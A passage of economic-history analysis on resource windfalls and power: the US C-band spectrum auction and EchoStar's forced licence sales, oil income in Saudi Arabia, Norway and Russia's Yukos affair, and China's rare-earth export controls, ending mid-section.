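For decades, satellite companies used the frequencies from 3.7 to 4.2 gigahertz, part of the C-band, to deliver programmes to cable systems and television stations. The companies had never bid for these frequencies. 5G mobile networks then made the band far more valuable, because signals in this range can carry a lot of data and still cover a neighbourhood. In 2018 the main operators, led by Intelsat and SES, proposed to clear part of the band and sell it privately, and late in their campaign they offered the Treasury a share of the proceeds. In November 2019 the FCC's chairman chose a public auction instead, and Intelsat's share price collapsed.

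Bidding began in December 2020, and the sale raised about $81.2 billion for 280 megahertz. The winners also had to pay the satellite operators' moving costs, plus $9.7 billion for moving early. Of that $9.7 billion, Intelsat's share was about $4.9 billion and SES's about $4 billion. Excluding moving costs, the operators received about 11% of what the bidders paid, and the Treasury received about 89%.

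The operators could still charge for moving quickly, because they could have dragged out the move. The FCC wanted the first 100 megahertz clear by December 2021 and the other 180 by December 2023, instead of all of it by December 2025. If every megahertz is worth the same, the spectrum would be clear about 2.7 years sooner on average. At a 5% discount rate, having an $81 billion asset that much sooner is worth about $10 billion. So the operators seem to have received roughly the full value of clearing the spectrum early, but very little of the underlying windfall.

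The auction did much less to spread the spectrum among companies. The country's three largest mobile carriers accounted for 96% of the money bid, with Verizon bidding $45.5 billion, AT&T $23.4 billion and T-Mobile $9.3 billion.

### EchoStar's sale under pressure

EchoStar, a satellite company that its founder Charlie Ergen controls, spent more than a decade collecting mobile licences through its subsidiary Dish. In 2025 EchoStar agreed to sell two large batches of them.

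| Licences | How Dish got them | Approximate cost | Buyer and price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 MHz and 3.45 GHz | FCC auctions that ended in 2017 and 2022 | $13.5 billion | AT&T, $22.65 billion |
| Two bands near 2 GHz (AWS-4 and H-Block) | Two bankrupt satellite firms in 2012, and an auction in 2014 | $4.4 billion | SpaceX, $17 billion |

These costs leave out interest. EchoStar's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report to investors, values the AT&T batch at $16.8 billion including interest, which cuts the gain from about $9 billion to under $6 billion. Most of the rise in the SpaceX batch's value started with a change in usage rights. The bankrupt firms' frequencies were mainly for satellite phones, but in December 2012 the FCC decided to let Dish use them for an ordinary mobile network, without an auction.

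Dish's network attracted few customers. According to Ars Technica's *FCC angers small carriers by helping AT&T and Starlink buy EchoStar spectrum* (2026), SpaceX alleged that Dish "barely uses" the frequencies, and Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman, then threatened to revoke the licences. The FCC had extended Dish's construction deadlines in September 2024, but it opened a review in May 2025. EchoStar withheld interest payments while the review was pending. EchoStar says the FCC made clear that the company must sell a material amount of spectrum or face wide-ranging revocation of its licences.

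EchoStar signed spectrum sales with AT&T on 25 August and with SpaceX on 7 September. The next day, the FCC wrote that Carr had asked staff to end the investigation and find that EchoStar had met its obligations. EchoStar (2025) told investors that the sales had been "instrumental" in resolving the review. The White House and the FCC had heard about the AT&T deal before the public did, according to Bloomberg Law's *AT&T to Buy EchoStar Spectrum Licenses for About $23 Billion* (2025).

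A company complained about a competitor's licences and ended up buying many of them after the regulator had threatened the holder, though none of this proves a corrupt bargain. The FCC could have revoked the licences and auctioned them, with the money going to the Treasury, but that might have taken years. When the start-up NextWave went bankrupt after bidding $4.7 billion in 1996, the FCC cancelled its licences, and the dispute lasted until the Supreme Court ruled for NextWave in 2003. AT&T, by contrast, had its new 3.45 GHz frequencies working at 23,000 sites within weeks of the deal, according to an FCC release (2026).

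The FCC approved both sales on 12 May 2026. Its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) on the SpaceX purchase lets SpaceX use the frequencies from satellites, ground masts or both, provided it meets deadlines for building the service. This makes the licences more useful than they were when Dish held them. The order covers 65 megahertz, because EchoStar had added a third band in return for another $2.6 billion in SpaceX shares.

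The AT&T sale closed on 28 July. Dish's network subsidiary had filed for bankruptcy a month earlier, after it stopped paying the companies whose towers it rented. Capacity's *FCC approves $40bn EchoStar spectrum sale to AT&T and SpaceX* (2026) puts the unpaid tower contracts at more than $9 billion. EchoStar argues that the FCC forced the sale, and that this released Dish from the contracts. As a condition of approval, the FCC required $2.4 billion of AT&T's money to be set aside for such claims. EchoStar called this an "unprecedented involuntary escrow condition" in a statement to Fierce Network (*FCC gives conditional OK to EchoStar’s spectrum sales to AT&T, SpaceX*). Neenan's *Dish Reaches Settlements with Former Business Partners for $824 Million* (2026) reports that Dish had settled with some former partners for that amount by 7 December, but not with Crown Castle, which is asking for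 the most.

EchoStar's gain may still grow, because SpaceX is to pay up to $11.1 billion of the price in shares, about 261.8 million of them at a fixed $42.40 each. The shares were trading at $127.44 on 27 November, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Class A Shares Decline 12.25% Over 30 Days to Nov. 27* (2026). At that price they are worth $33.4 billion, and the whole sale to SpaceX is worth about $42 billion instead of $19.6 billion. EchoStar doesn't receive the shares until the final transfer, due around 30 November 2027, and their price could fall sharply before then. EchoStar has also set up a new division, EchoStar Capital, to invest in other businesses, so part of the windfall may soon be in assets unrelated to radio.

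### What auctions fix and what they leave

An auction with several serious bidders is a good way to decide who gets the first windfall. If one company expects a licence to be worth $10 billion and the next expects $9 billion, the government collects about $9 billion and the winner keeps only about $1 billion. An auction also gives officials less room to do favours. The FCC could not have quietly improved KTBC's position if other Texans had been free to bid for the better frequency.

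An auction collects only what bidders expect a licence to be worth on the day. If the licence later triples in value, the holder keeps the gain, as EchoStar did with the frequencies it had bought in 2017 and 2022. This has some justification, because holders also bear the losses when they overpay, and a government that took every later gain would scare off bidders. The argument is much weaker when the gain comes from an FCC decision, as it did in 2012. The FCC could charge for the extra rights or auction them, as it would a new licence.

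Spectrum auctions can make concentration worse. Suppose a newcomer would earn $5 billion from a set of licences. A large carrier would earn only $2 billion from using them, but it would lose $6 billion of its existing profits if the newcomer entered the market. The carrier will therefore bid up to $8 billion and win at a little over $5 billion. The Treasury gets a good price, but customers pay more for service for years afterwards because the carrier kept a competitor out.

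The FCC has tried to counter this, with mixed results. It offers small firms a discount, and in an auction that ended in 2015 two bidders claimed discounts worth $3.3 billion. The FCC refused them because it found that Dish controlled both bidders. The FCC also limits how much a company may win at auction, but this does little if the company can buy more licences later. In the 3.45 GHz auction, no bidder could take more than 40 of the 100 megahertz in any area. AT&T won 40 in most of the country, and EchoStar's licences bring its total to about 70. The limit applied only for a set time, and the FCC waived it in its December 2025 *Memorandum Opinion and Order* on AT&T's purchase of licences from the regional carrier UScellular.

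The sales have also ended the government's attempt to create a fourth national carrier. In 2019 the Justice Department allowed T-Mobile to buy Sprint on the understanding that Dish would build a competing network. In July 2026 a judge ended that obligation at the department's request, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EchoStar, AT&T Close $23 Billion Spectrum Sale* (2026). EchoStar's mobile brand, Boost, now runs largely on AT&T's network. Neenan (2026) reports in *EchoStar Wireless Losses Worse Than Expected* that Boost lost 182,000 customers in the third quarter, leaving it with nearly 7.2 million.

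SpaceX may turn out to be a stronger competitor than Dish was. In October 2026 it bought more licences, at 800 MHz, to launch its own mobile carrier (SatNews, 2026, *SpaceX Acquires Grain Management’s 800 MHz Spectrum Portfolio*). Shares in Verizon and AT&T fell 7% on the news (Moadel, 2026, *SpaceX Climbs 4% on Nationwide Low-Band Spectrum Deal for Starlink Mobile*), so investors seem to expect real competition. But SpaceX also launches rockets and rents out AI chips, and its AI business overtook its satellite internet service in the third quarter (Jewett, 2026, *Starlink Growth Slows as AI Takes the Lead at SpaceX*). Mobile customers may get lower prices from a company that is gaining power in several industries at once. The FCC is now preparing to auction more of the C-band, and the three big carriers and SpaceX will probably be the only bidders able to pay for a national share.

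## Oil in Saudi Arabia, Norway and Russia

Between October 1973 and January 1974, the Persian Gulf governments roughly quadrupled the official price of their oil. In Saudi Arabia the money went to a royal family, and in Norway, which was just starting to produce oil, it went to a state that voters controlled. In Russia, a few businessmen acquired oil companies cheaply in the 1990s. The companies rose sharply in value, but the state later broke up one of the largest and took its fields.

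### The price rise of 1973–1974

At the time, oil companies paid tax on a "posted price", a list price that could differ from what buyers paid. In February 1971, according to GEO ExPro, 22 companies and six Middle Eastern governments agreed in Tehran to raise it from $1.80 to $2.18 a barrel for light Saudi crude and to give the governments 55% of the profits. By 1 October 1973 the posted price was $3.01. On 16 October the Gulf governments raised it to $5.12 without the companies' consent, and from 1 January 1974 they set it at $11.65.

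A government took an eighth of the posted price, P, as a royalty. It then took 55% of what remained after the royalty and the cost of production, which in Saudi Arabia was about 12 cents:

income per barrel = P/8 + 0.55 × (P − P/8 − 0.12)

This comes to $1.76 at the old price and $7.00 at the new one. Time's *OIL*, a report from the period, also gives $7 for Saudi Arabia. It puts the profit of Aramco, the mainly American-owned company that pumped the oil, at a little over 50 cents a barrel. The Saudi government was earning four times as much per barrel from the same wells as it had three months earlier.

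Arab producers also cut supply. Fortune (2023) recounts that they banned shipments to the United States, which had airlifted weapons to Israel during its war with Egypt and Syria, and reduced output by 5% a month. By November they were producing 4.4 million barrels a day less than in September, a loss of about 7.5% of world output. Drivers and factories can't replace their cars and boilers in a few weeks, so higher prices reduce consumption only slightly at first. If a 1% higher price reduces consumption by only 0.05%, the price must rise to about 4.7 times its old level to reduce consumption by 7.5%. If consumption responds twice as strongly, the price must rise to slightly more than twice its old level.

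The price stayed up even after the producers restored most of their output and lifted the embargo on the United States in March 1974. This was partly because companies owed $7 on each barrel under the tax rules, and none would sell for less than that. Exporters had also discovered how much buyers would pay.

Other producers could not quickly undercut them. American output had peaked in 1970, and Texas regulators had restricted the state's wells for decades but had let them run at full capacity since 1972. Alaska's largest field, found in 1968, sent no oil to market until a pipeline opened in 1977. HISTORY.com's *Energy Crisis (1970s)* (2010) adds that policymakers in Washington had assumed Arab exporters could not do without American customers. The Chicago Fed (1986) dates the peak of the exporters' influence to 1979–82, after the Iranian revolution had pushed prices up again. Imported crude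 then cost Americans about 14 times as much as in early 1973, or more than six times after inflation.

The exporting countries had a combined surplus of about $60 billion in 1974 and could not spend it all at home. They put much of it into Western banks and US government bonds, and the banks lent heavily to countries such as Brazil and Mexico. Jewish Virtual Library's *The United States and the Oil Embargo* describes a shift in the world's financial balance of power towards the oil producers, though they kept most of their savings where Western governments could freeze them.

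### How Saudi Arabia took over Aramco

Aramco began with a concession that the Saudi king granted to Standard Oil of California in 1933. By 1948 four American companies owned it, and from 1950 the king received half the profits. Gulf governments then won better terms in a series of agreements. Resources' *International Oil* reports that their average income rose from 86 cents a barrel in 1970 to $1.24 in 1971.

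In 1972 the Saudi government agreed to buy a 25% share of Aramco for more than $500 million. According to Time, the agreement would have raised its share to 51% only in 1982. After the oil price rose, the government increased its share much faster. The Saudi Gazette puts the share at 60% in 1974 and 100% by 1980, and Saudi Aramco's *1980s*, a company timeline, says the last purchase took financial effect from 1976. In 1988 the Saudi cabinet decided to create a national company to replace Aramco. The Los Angeles Times' *Saudis Will Form State Oil Firm to Reduce U.S. Role* described this as the end of a 15-year effort.

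The first payment implied a value of a little over $2 billion for the whole company. The price was based on the book value of wells, pipelines and other equipment, so the oil in the ground was effectively free. The government's oil revenue was about $22.6 billion in 1974 alone, up from $4.3 billion in 1973 and $1.2 billion in 1970.

Buying Aramco slowly had advantages for the Saudis. When Iran nationalised its oil all at once in 1951, the big companies refused to handle it, and two years later a coup backed by Britain and the United States overthrew the prime minister. The Saudis kept Aramco's American engineers and customers. Under terms agreed in 1976, the four companies would keep running the fields for 21 cents a barrel and would market most of the oil. The companies' retreat resembles the gradual shift in power that Powell analysed, because at each step they had more to lose from a fight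 than from another concession.

### What the money bought

Saudi Arabia's five-year plan for 1975–1980 budgeted about $140 billion, several times the cost of the previous plan. The government hired Saudis in large numbers and provided free schooling, free medical care and interest-free home loans. It also subsidised fuel, water and electricity. In the early 1980s it paid farmers about $1,000 a tonne for wheat, several times the world price, and by the end of the decade the country was a major wheat exporter.

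Most Saudis received oil money through the government rather than by working in the industry. Aramco's annual review for 1973 puts local spending by the company and its foreign employees, excluding royalties and corporate tax, at about $635 million, or about a seventh of what the government received from oil that year. The ruling family could therefore decide who got most of the windfall.

In 1981 the family persuaded the Reagan administration to sell it five AWACS radar planes and other military equipment for $8.5 billion. Israel's supporters fiercely opposed the sale, but the US Senate let it go ahead by 52 votes to 48. The same year Saudi Arabia agreed to lend the International Monetary Fund roughly $10 billion, and its share of the fund's votes about doubled. The kingdom also paid for mosques and religious schools abroad, lent Iraq billions during the war with Iran, and matched American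 spending on the Afghan rebels fighting the Soviet army.

This influence had limits. Egypt had received a lot of Saudi aid since the 1973 war, yet it signed a peace treaty with Israel in 1979 and kept to it after losing the aid. The embargo did not end American support for Israel either. Saudi money worked best where the recipient already wanted to do what the Saudis were paying for, as in Afghanistan.

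### The rentier state

The economist Hossein Mahdavy started the modern theory of the rentier state with a 1970 essay on Iran. He defined rentier states as countries that regularly receive large amounts of rent from abroad. Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani developed the idea in *The Rentier State* (1987). Beblawi added that in such states the government receives the rent directly and only a few people help to produce it, while everyone else distributes or spends it. Luciani distinguished states that rely on taxing production from "allocation states", which get more than 40% of their revenue from oil or other foreign sources and account for a large part of the economy's spending.

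The political argument is that a government funded by oil has little need to bargain with taxpayers. It does not need detailed records of what people earn, and it can hand out jobs and contracts. Citizens who want more can expect to gain more by finding a patron than by forming a party, because any law the party won would also help their rivals.

Saudi Arabia fits much of this description. The government largely stopped taxing personal incomes during the boom, and no elected body decided how to spend the oil money. But the royal family already ruled without a parliament when drillers found commercial quantities of oil in 1938, so at most oil helped an absolute monarchy survive in a period when officers overthrew the kings of Egypt, Iraq and Libya. Iran is harder for the theory to explain, because the Shah fell in early 1979 after five years of enormous oil income, and strikes by oil workers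 helped bring him down. Data from many countries can test the general claim better than these two histories.

Steffen Hertog's *Princes, Brokers, and Bureaucrats* (2010) questions whether a single ruler controlled everything the oil money built. He traces how, from the 1950s onwards, senior princes and a few favoured commoners acquired parts of the Saudi state and ran them as separate domains. Plentiful oil money let each agency grow without cooperating with the others. Some, such as the central bank and the petrochemical company SABIC, became very capable, while others mostly provided jobs. When the leadership later wanted to reform the economy, for example by getting private firms to employ more Saudis, it struggled to coordinate its own ministries.

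Hertog's account is persuasive because it explains why the same government could run first-rate companies and ineffective offices. It also implies that the family's power was limited. The family could keep rivals out and decide who got rich, but it had much less ability to change how millions of people worked once they depended on what it had given them.

### The price fall of 1986

High prices eventually brought new oil from Alaska, Mexico and the North Sea, while importing countries used less. Saudi Arabia tried to hold the price up by cutting its output from about 10 million barrels a day in 1981 to little more than 2 million in the summer of 1985. It then gave up this effort and began to win back customers. The price fell from around $30 a barrel in November 1985 to about $10 in July 1986. Saudi oil revenue, which had passed $100 billion in 1981, was under $20 billion in 1986.

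The kingdom lost its power over the market, as Marshall's reasoning about scattered stones would suggest, though the supply response took about a decade. The royal family stayed in power at home. It spent its foreign savings, postponed projects, borrowed from Saudi banks and pension funds, and ran deficits for most of the next fifteen years. In January 1988 it announced an income tax on foreign workers, but withdrew it within days after an outcry. If the rentier theory is right, a long fall in rents should lead to taxes and then to demands for a say in government. Some Saudis did petition for reform in the early 1990s, and the king created a consultative council, but he appointed all its members.

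By 1986 oil money had paid for an army, police, and millions of jobs and subsidies. It had also helped to secure an ally that sent half a million troops when Iraq invaded neighbouring Kuwait in 1990. Crude exports still supplied over half of the government's revenue in the early 1990s, according to the encyclopedia entry *Saudi Arabian Oil Company*. The family's rule therefore survived a deep and long fall in oil income, but this doesn't show that it could have survived without oil.

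### Norway before the oil

Norway had a constitution from 1814, governments answerable to parliament from 1884 and votes for all adults from 1913. It also had experience with a resource that had suddenly become valuable. Electricity made waterfalls more valuable around 1900, as it had copper claims at Butte, and foreign companies began buying the falls. From 1906, parliament passed laws requiring a licence to buy a waterfall. Under many of these licences, the falls and their power stations would pass to the state without payment after several decades.

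Norwegian law made offshore oil state property in 1963, when almost nobody expected much from it (Leerberg, Brøvig and Espeland, *Norway*, 2022). In 1958 the national geological survey had advised the foreign ministry to disregard the chance of oil off the coast. Still, when the American company Phillips offered $160,000 a month in 1962 for the right to explore, the government took this as a bid for exclusive rights and refused.

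Phillips found the first big field in 1969, under a licence that the state had issued on its own terms. By then no private owner had a claim to the seabed, and no Norwegian fortune depended on it. Establishing state control may have been the most useful step of all, and it was easy because it came before the repricing.

### The 78% tax

Companies with licences still stood to gain enormously when the oil price quadrupled. In June 1975, after they had invested, Norway's parliament passed the Petroleum Taxation Act, which added a special tax to the ordinary tax on company profits. The companies complained but stayed, because the remaining profits were good and they trusted the government not to confiscate their platforms.

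Norway's ordinary company tax is now 22% and its special petroleum tax is 71.8%, according to *The petroleum tax system*, a government guide on Norskpetroleum.no. Companies deduct the ordinary tax before calculating the special tax. On a profit of 100, they pay 22 in ordinary tax and 56 in special tax (71.8% of the remaining 78), a combined rate of 78%.

Norway shares oil companies' investment costs, so its 78% tax doesn't deter investors as a tax that high normally would. Since 2022, a company has been able to deduct an investment in full from the special tax base in the year it makes it. If the company has no profit to deduct it from, the state pays it the tax value of the loss the following year. Suppose a company invests 100 and gets back 120 a year later. Ignoring the ordinary tax and the delay in repayment, the state bears 71.8 of the cost and later takes 71.8% of the 120. The company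 puts in 28.2 of its own money and gets back 33.8, so it still earns 20%. A field worth developing without the special tax is therefore still worth developing with it, even though the tax takes most of the economic rent.

A company could try to avoid tax by selling its oil cheaply to a sister firm in a low-tax country. A public council therefore sets "norm prices" for oil, based on what independent buyers would pay, and companies must use them to calculate their tax.

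The Norwegian state earns petroleum income from ownership as well as tax. It has owned direct shares in fields and pipelines since 1985, paying its part of the costs, and it holds 67% of the oil company Equinor. Norskpetroleum.no's *The government's revenues* estimates the state's net income from petroleum in 2025 at 656 billion kroner, including 373 billion from tax and 239 billion from the direct shares. A country that copied only Norway's tax rate would leave out the sources of more than 40% of that income.

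### The fund and the spending rule

Norway set up its oil fund in 1990 but paid nothing in until 1996. The first deposit was just under two billion kroner (about $305 million), according to the news site The Local. All the state's net petroleum income now goes into the fund. Since 2001 governments have followed a rule that limits their spending from the fund, over time, to its expected return after inflation. According to Norskpetroleum.no's *Management of revenues*, that return is estimated at 3% a year, and the rule allows more spending in a slump and less in a boom.

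The fund was worth 22,014 billion kroner on 30 September 2026, after losing 670 billion in three months, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026). *Norwegens Staatsfonds mit Milliardenverlust* (trend, 2026) gives its value as about $2.3 trillion. At 3%, the rule would let the government spend about 660 billion kroner a year, even after the wells run dry. That is roughly what the state earned from petroleum in 2025. More than half of the fund's value comes from investment returns rather than oil.

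When the parties agreed on the rule in 2001, the fund held only about 600 billion kroner. Norges Bank Investment Management, which manages the fund, writes in *The fund worth 10,000 billion kroner* that nobody had expected it to grow so large. As with the seabed in 1963, it was easier to agree on restraint before anyone knew how much money was at stake.

The fund invests only abroad, mainly to keep oil money from overheating Norway's economy. This also prevents any government from using it to buy Norwegian newspapers or rescue a friend's company. It is the largest single investor in the world. Norges Bank Investment Management's *The fund* (2017), a page that the manager keeps up to date, says the fund owns an average of 1.5% of every listed company and that this gives it some influence over how they operate. In June 2026, eight of its fifteen largest holdings were in companies that make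 chips or chipmaking machines, which the AI boom had repriced. Those eight holdings were worth about 2,000 billion kroner, or about 9% of the fund.

### Whether the tools or the democracy did the work

The order of events suggests that democracy, rather than the oil fund, prevented Norway's oil income from concentrating power. The income started in 1971, but the fund received no money until 1996. Governments of the 1970s borrowed against future oil income and spent heavily on subsidies, yet no party or family captured the state. Unlike Saudi Arabia, Norway changed governments after the oil price fell in 1986. Prime Minister Kåre Willoch resigned that May after parliament rejected his plan to raise petrol tax, and the opposition took over.

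Funds also exist in countries where rulers face much weaker checks. Kuwait began saving oil money abroad in 1953, and its emirs have suspended parliament three times since independence, most recently in 2024. A fund can stop a government from spending too fast only if someone can punish the government for breaking the rules. In Norway a simple majority in parliament could change the spending rule at any time, so the rule depends on voters and rival parties to enforce it.

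Norway's policy tools still mattered. Without the special tax and the state's own shares, much more of the windfall would have gone to oil companies, leaving Norwegians less public money to debate. The spending rule probably explains why so much of the money is still there. It also keeps taxes high, which gives Norwegians the usual reasons to watch how the government spends them. Democracy seems to have kept the windfall from becoming concentrated power, while the tools made the windfall large and lasting. One country can't settle whether democracy made the difference, and Norway was also rich, peaceful and small when the oil came.

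### Loans for shares in Russia

Russia had neither a settled democracy nor settled ownership when it began to sell its oil industry. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the government divided the fields among new companies. By 1995 it badly needed money, but parliament had banned it from selling its oil shares. To get round the ban, the banker Vladimir Potanin proposed that private lenders lend the government about $800 million and hold shares in 12 large companies as security. If the government had not repaid them by September 1996, the lenders could auction the shares and keep 30% of any profit.

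The government did not repay, and the lenders usually sold the shares to themselves. They had also rigged the earlier auctions for the right to lend. In the auction for Sibneft, an oil company, The Moscow Times' *Auctions End on Contentious Note* reported a winning bid of $100.3 million against a rival bid of $100.1 million. Menatep, a bank among the rival bidders, guaranteed the winning bid, and Stolichny Bank, one of the winners, guaranteed the rival bid. The Moscow Times' *Auctions Were Loans For Buddies* noted that officials had used a technicality to reject a bid from a bank that publicly criticised the scheme.

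Menatep belonged to Mikhail Khodorkovsky, then 32, and his partners. In December 1995 they won 78% of the oil company Yukos, including 45% through loans for shares. The stock market valued all of Yukos at $646 million in October 1995, $235 million at the end of 1999 and $32.8 billion in 2003. The state had received about $160 million for the 45% stake, which would have been worth nearly $15 billion at the 2003 valuation. *The Role of Oligarchs in Russian Capitalism* (Guriev and Rachinsky, 2006) lists $24.4 billion of wealth under Khodorkovsky's name.

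### How cheap the shares were

Treisman (2010), in *"Loans for Shares" Revisited*, agrees that the auctions looked corrupt but disputes most of the rest of the story. The shares made up only 8–10% of the Russian stock market's value at the time. He compares what the state received with what the shares were worth on the market in October 1995:

| Company | Stake | State received | Market value | Discount |
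|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yukos | 45% | $160 million | $291 million | 45% |
| Sibneft | 51% | $107 million | $128 million | 16% |
| Norilsk Nickel | 38% | $230 million | $264 million | 13% |
| Surgutneftegaz | 40% | $88 million | $288 million | 69% |
| LUKoil | 5% | $41 million | $383 million | 89% |

New private owners bought the stakes in Yukos, Sibneft and Norilsk Nickel at a combined discount of $185 million. The Soviet-era managers of Surgutneftegaz and LUKoil got stakes in their own companies at a discount of $542 million. Governments elsewhere have sold shares about 34% below the market price on average, so Treisman finds most of the new owners' discounts unremarkable.

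Buyers also took risks. Most people expected the Communists to win the June 1996 presidential election and cancel the sales. When the businessman Boris Berezovsky was looking for partners to bid for Sibneft, the investor George Soros reportedly told an associate, Alex Goldfarb, that the shares were worth nothing. Treisman calculates that $150 million spread across the Russian stock market in September 1998, with no part in any rigged auction, would have grown to $8.4 billion by May 2008.

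Treisman's evidence rules out the cruder versions of the story, but using the market price as the benchmark favors the buyers, because that price came from small trades in a tiny market and a buyer normally pays extra for control of a company. Treisman reports that excluded bidders sometimes opened their envelopes to show offers tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars higher than the winning bid. The figure for Surgutneftegaz needs a correction in the other direction, because its buyer was also required to pay off $227 million of the company's tax debts. If the buyer did pay them, most of that discount disappears, though the managers still come out ahead because of LUKoil.

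The buyers also had some control over the political risk. They owned television stations and newspapers, could fund Boris Yeltsin's re-election campaign, and would get the shares only after the election. Treisman doubts that the scheme was needed to win their support, since they already feared the Communists. But when buyers can help remove the risk that makes an asset cheap, the low price is partly a reward for political power they already have.

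Not all of the later gain was a windfall. Yukos's pretax profits rose 36-fold between 1996 and 2001, while the average oil price rose only from $21 to $24 a barrel. The company brought in foreign engineers and managers. From 1999 to 2003, output grew by 62% at the three oil companies that the new owners had bought through the scheme, compared with 15% at three state-owned ones. But the owners also gained by diluting the stakes of small shareholders, and Yukos cut its tax bill by selling oil through trading companies in low-tax regions of Russia. Norway's norm prices are meant to stop companies from reducing their taxes in this way.

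### The end of Yukos

For a few years Khodorkovsky had considerable political influence. He funded opposition parties, including the Communists, and his partner Vladimir Dubov chaired parliament's subcommittee on taxation. In February 2003, at a televised meeting in the Kremlin, Khodorkovsky lectured President Vladimir Putin on corruption. He was also merging Yukos with Sibneft and discussing a deal with an American oil company.

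Much of what is known about the state's response comes from the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Final Award* (2014), in a case Yukos shareholders brought against Russia. On 2 July 2003, police arrested Khodorkovsky's close associate Platon Lebedev in his hospital bed. On 11 July, masked officers searched the company's computers for about 17 hours. On 25 October, special forces arrested Khodorkovsky at gunpoint at a Siberian airport. He resigned nine days later and stayed in custody for ten years.

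The evidence about motive is mostly testimony from people on Khodorkovsky's side. Mikhail Kasyanov, then prime minister, later said that a conversation with Putin had convinced him that Khodorkovsky had crossed a line by paying the Communists. The tribunal did not accept that the Kremlin meeting started the affair, because officials had already been questioning Yukos's taxes, but it found that they stepped up their investigations from around that time. In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights criticised Khodorkovsky's arrest and the conditions of his detention, but held that he had not proved a political motive.

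The tax claims are firmer evidence. Officials taxed Yukos on the trading companies' sales as if they were its own. They also charged it value-added tax on exports, which are normally exempt, partly because the paperwork was in the trading companies' names. When Yukos filed new returns in its own name, the authorities rejected them for covering a year instead of a month. The tribunal accepted that Yukos had abused the low-tax regions, but concluded that Russia "would have done whatever was necessary" to impose the tax.

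In December 2004 the state auctioned Yukos's main oil fields to satisfy the tax claims. An unknown company won the ten-minute auction, and the state oil firm Rosneft bought that company within days. Gazprom, the state gas company, acquired Sibneft in 2005, and a Moscow court declared Yukos bankrupt in 2006. The tribunal awarded the shareholders about $50 billion, after deducting 25% for Yukos's own misconduct. The Dutch Supreme Court rejected Russia's last appeal in October 2025, but Russia has refused to pay.

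Khodorkovsky had far more money than the Copper Kings and lost much more completely. When Amalgamated closed its mines in 1903, Montana's governor had nobody else to run them, whereas the Russian government had Rosneft to run Yukos's oil fields. Yukos could not move those fields out of reach, and the police, prosecutors and judges who might have protected its title worked for the government. The state had also taken control of the main private television network in 2001, so Khodorkovsky had nothing like Anaconda's newspapers. Most other rich owners stayed quiet in the hope of keeping their own companies.

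In a survey that Treisman cites, only 18.5% of Russians wanted to leave privatised companies with their current owners and change nothing. The figure was even lower in Hungary, at 13.3%, although privatisation had been much less controversial there, so the rigged auctions may not have been the main reason so few Russians wanted this.

The conflict also fits Fearon's account of promises that nobody can enforce. Many Russians believed that Putin had offered the tycoons a bargain in 2000, letting them keep their companies if they stayed out of politics. A merged Yukos with a large American shareholder would have been much harder to attack, so the government had a reason to act before the deals were complete. A Yukos director testified that in August 2003 Khodorkovsky described a way out, in which generals in the security service wanted him to sign a short confession that they would keep and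 use whenever they needed a favour. He refused to sign. If the story is true, the generals were asking for the guarantee that the 2000 bargain lacked.

The Russian government created an oil fund in January 2004 and put much of its growing oil revenue into it. After invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia drew heavily on the fund's successor to cover budget deficits.

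## Rare earths and China's export controls

China has gained a lot of bargaining power from rare earths, one of the world's smallest markets. When it began to require export licences for some rare-earth materials in 2025, carmakers had to stop production lines. The United States had imported only about $170 million worth of rare-earth compounds and metals in 2024, by the USGS's estimate. The oil market, in which Arab producers withheld supplies in 1973, was far larger: Saudi Arabia earned more than that from oil in three days of 1974.

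### From ore to magnet

Rare earths are 17 metallic elements with very similar chemistry. They are fairly plentiful in the Earth's crust but seldom concentrated enough to be worth mining. Magnets account for about 95% of the value of rare earths consumed, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA). Neodymium and praseodymium, mixed with iron and boron, make some of the strongest permanent magnets, which allow motors to be small but powerful. Heat weakens these magnets, so makers of car motors often add a little dysprosium or terbium, two of the scarcer "heavy" rare earths. Yttrium is used in coatings that keep jet engine parts from melting.

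Separating the elements from each other is the hard part. A refinery dissolves the concentrated ore in acid and mixes it with an oily liquid that takes up slightly more of one element than of its neighbour. If each round multiplies the ratio between the two by 1.5, a refinery starting with equal amounts needs about 17 rounds to reach 1,000 to 1. In practice, plants use hundreds of tanks because they have many elements to separate and must recover what each round leaves behind. The ore often contains thorium and uranium, so the waste can be radioactive.

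The Mountain Pass mine in California supplied most of the world's rare earths until the 1980s. It stopped refining in 1998 after leaks of radioactive waste water, and cheap Chinese supply helped close the mine in 2002. By 2024 China mined 60% of the world's magnet rare earths and refined 91%. It also made 94% of sintered magnets (pressed and baked from powder), up from about half in 2005. A country that opens a mine may therefore still depend on China. The Steenkampskraal mine in South Africa, for example, has lined up Chinese buyers for its first concentrate.

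### The dispute with Japan

In September 2010 a Chinese trawler rammed two Japanese coast guard ships in waters that both countries claim, and Japan arrested the captain. Later that month Japanese companies reported that their rare earth shipments were not leaving Chinese ports. China denied imposing an embargo, and scholars still disagree about whether it did.

ChinaTalk's *Critical Mineral Export Restrictions* collects much of the evidence for a stoppage in rare earth exports to Japan. An executive in China told the Japanese newspaper *Asahi* that customs officials had given instructions to stop exports until the 29th. In a Japanese government survey that month, all 31 companies that traded in rare earths reported obstacles. The stoppage lasted nearly two months, according to *Rare Earths and the East China Sea* (2012), from the French think tank Ifri.

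China had already cut its export quota for the year by 40% in July, before the collision. An earlier Ifri analysis noted that exporters were quickly using up what remained, so shipments to Japan could have fallen without any dispute. *Did China really ban rare earth metals exports to Japan?* also questions the supposed ban, which is now often cited as an example of Chinese economic leverage. Japanese import records from that autumn show no uniform fall across the country's ports.

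The quota alone does not easily explain the survey and the customs instructions, so officials probably did hold up shipments. The evidence that Beijing ordered this to punish Japan is weaker, and the evidence that it led Japan to release the captain is even weaker. Japan released him on 24 September, only days after the delays at the ports began and long before any factory could have run out of rare earths. China was also pressing Japan in other ways at the time and had detained four Japanese employees of a construction company.

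### Molycorp and the price spike

The quota hurt buyers far more than the dispute did. The price of cerium, which factories use to polish glass, rose from $4.15 a kilogram in January 2010 to $150.55 in July 2011, according to Human Progress' *China's Rare Earths Aren't as Rare as You Think*. Cerium is one of the cheapest rare earths, and its price rose 36-fold largely because the quota limited exports by weight, which raises the prices of cheap materials by the largest percentage. If the right to export a kilogram is worth $50, a $4 material costs foreigners $54 and a $300 material costs them $350.

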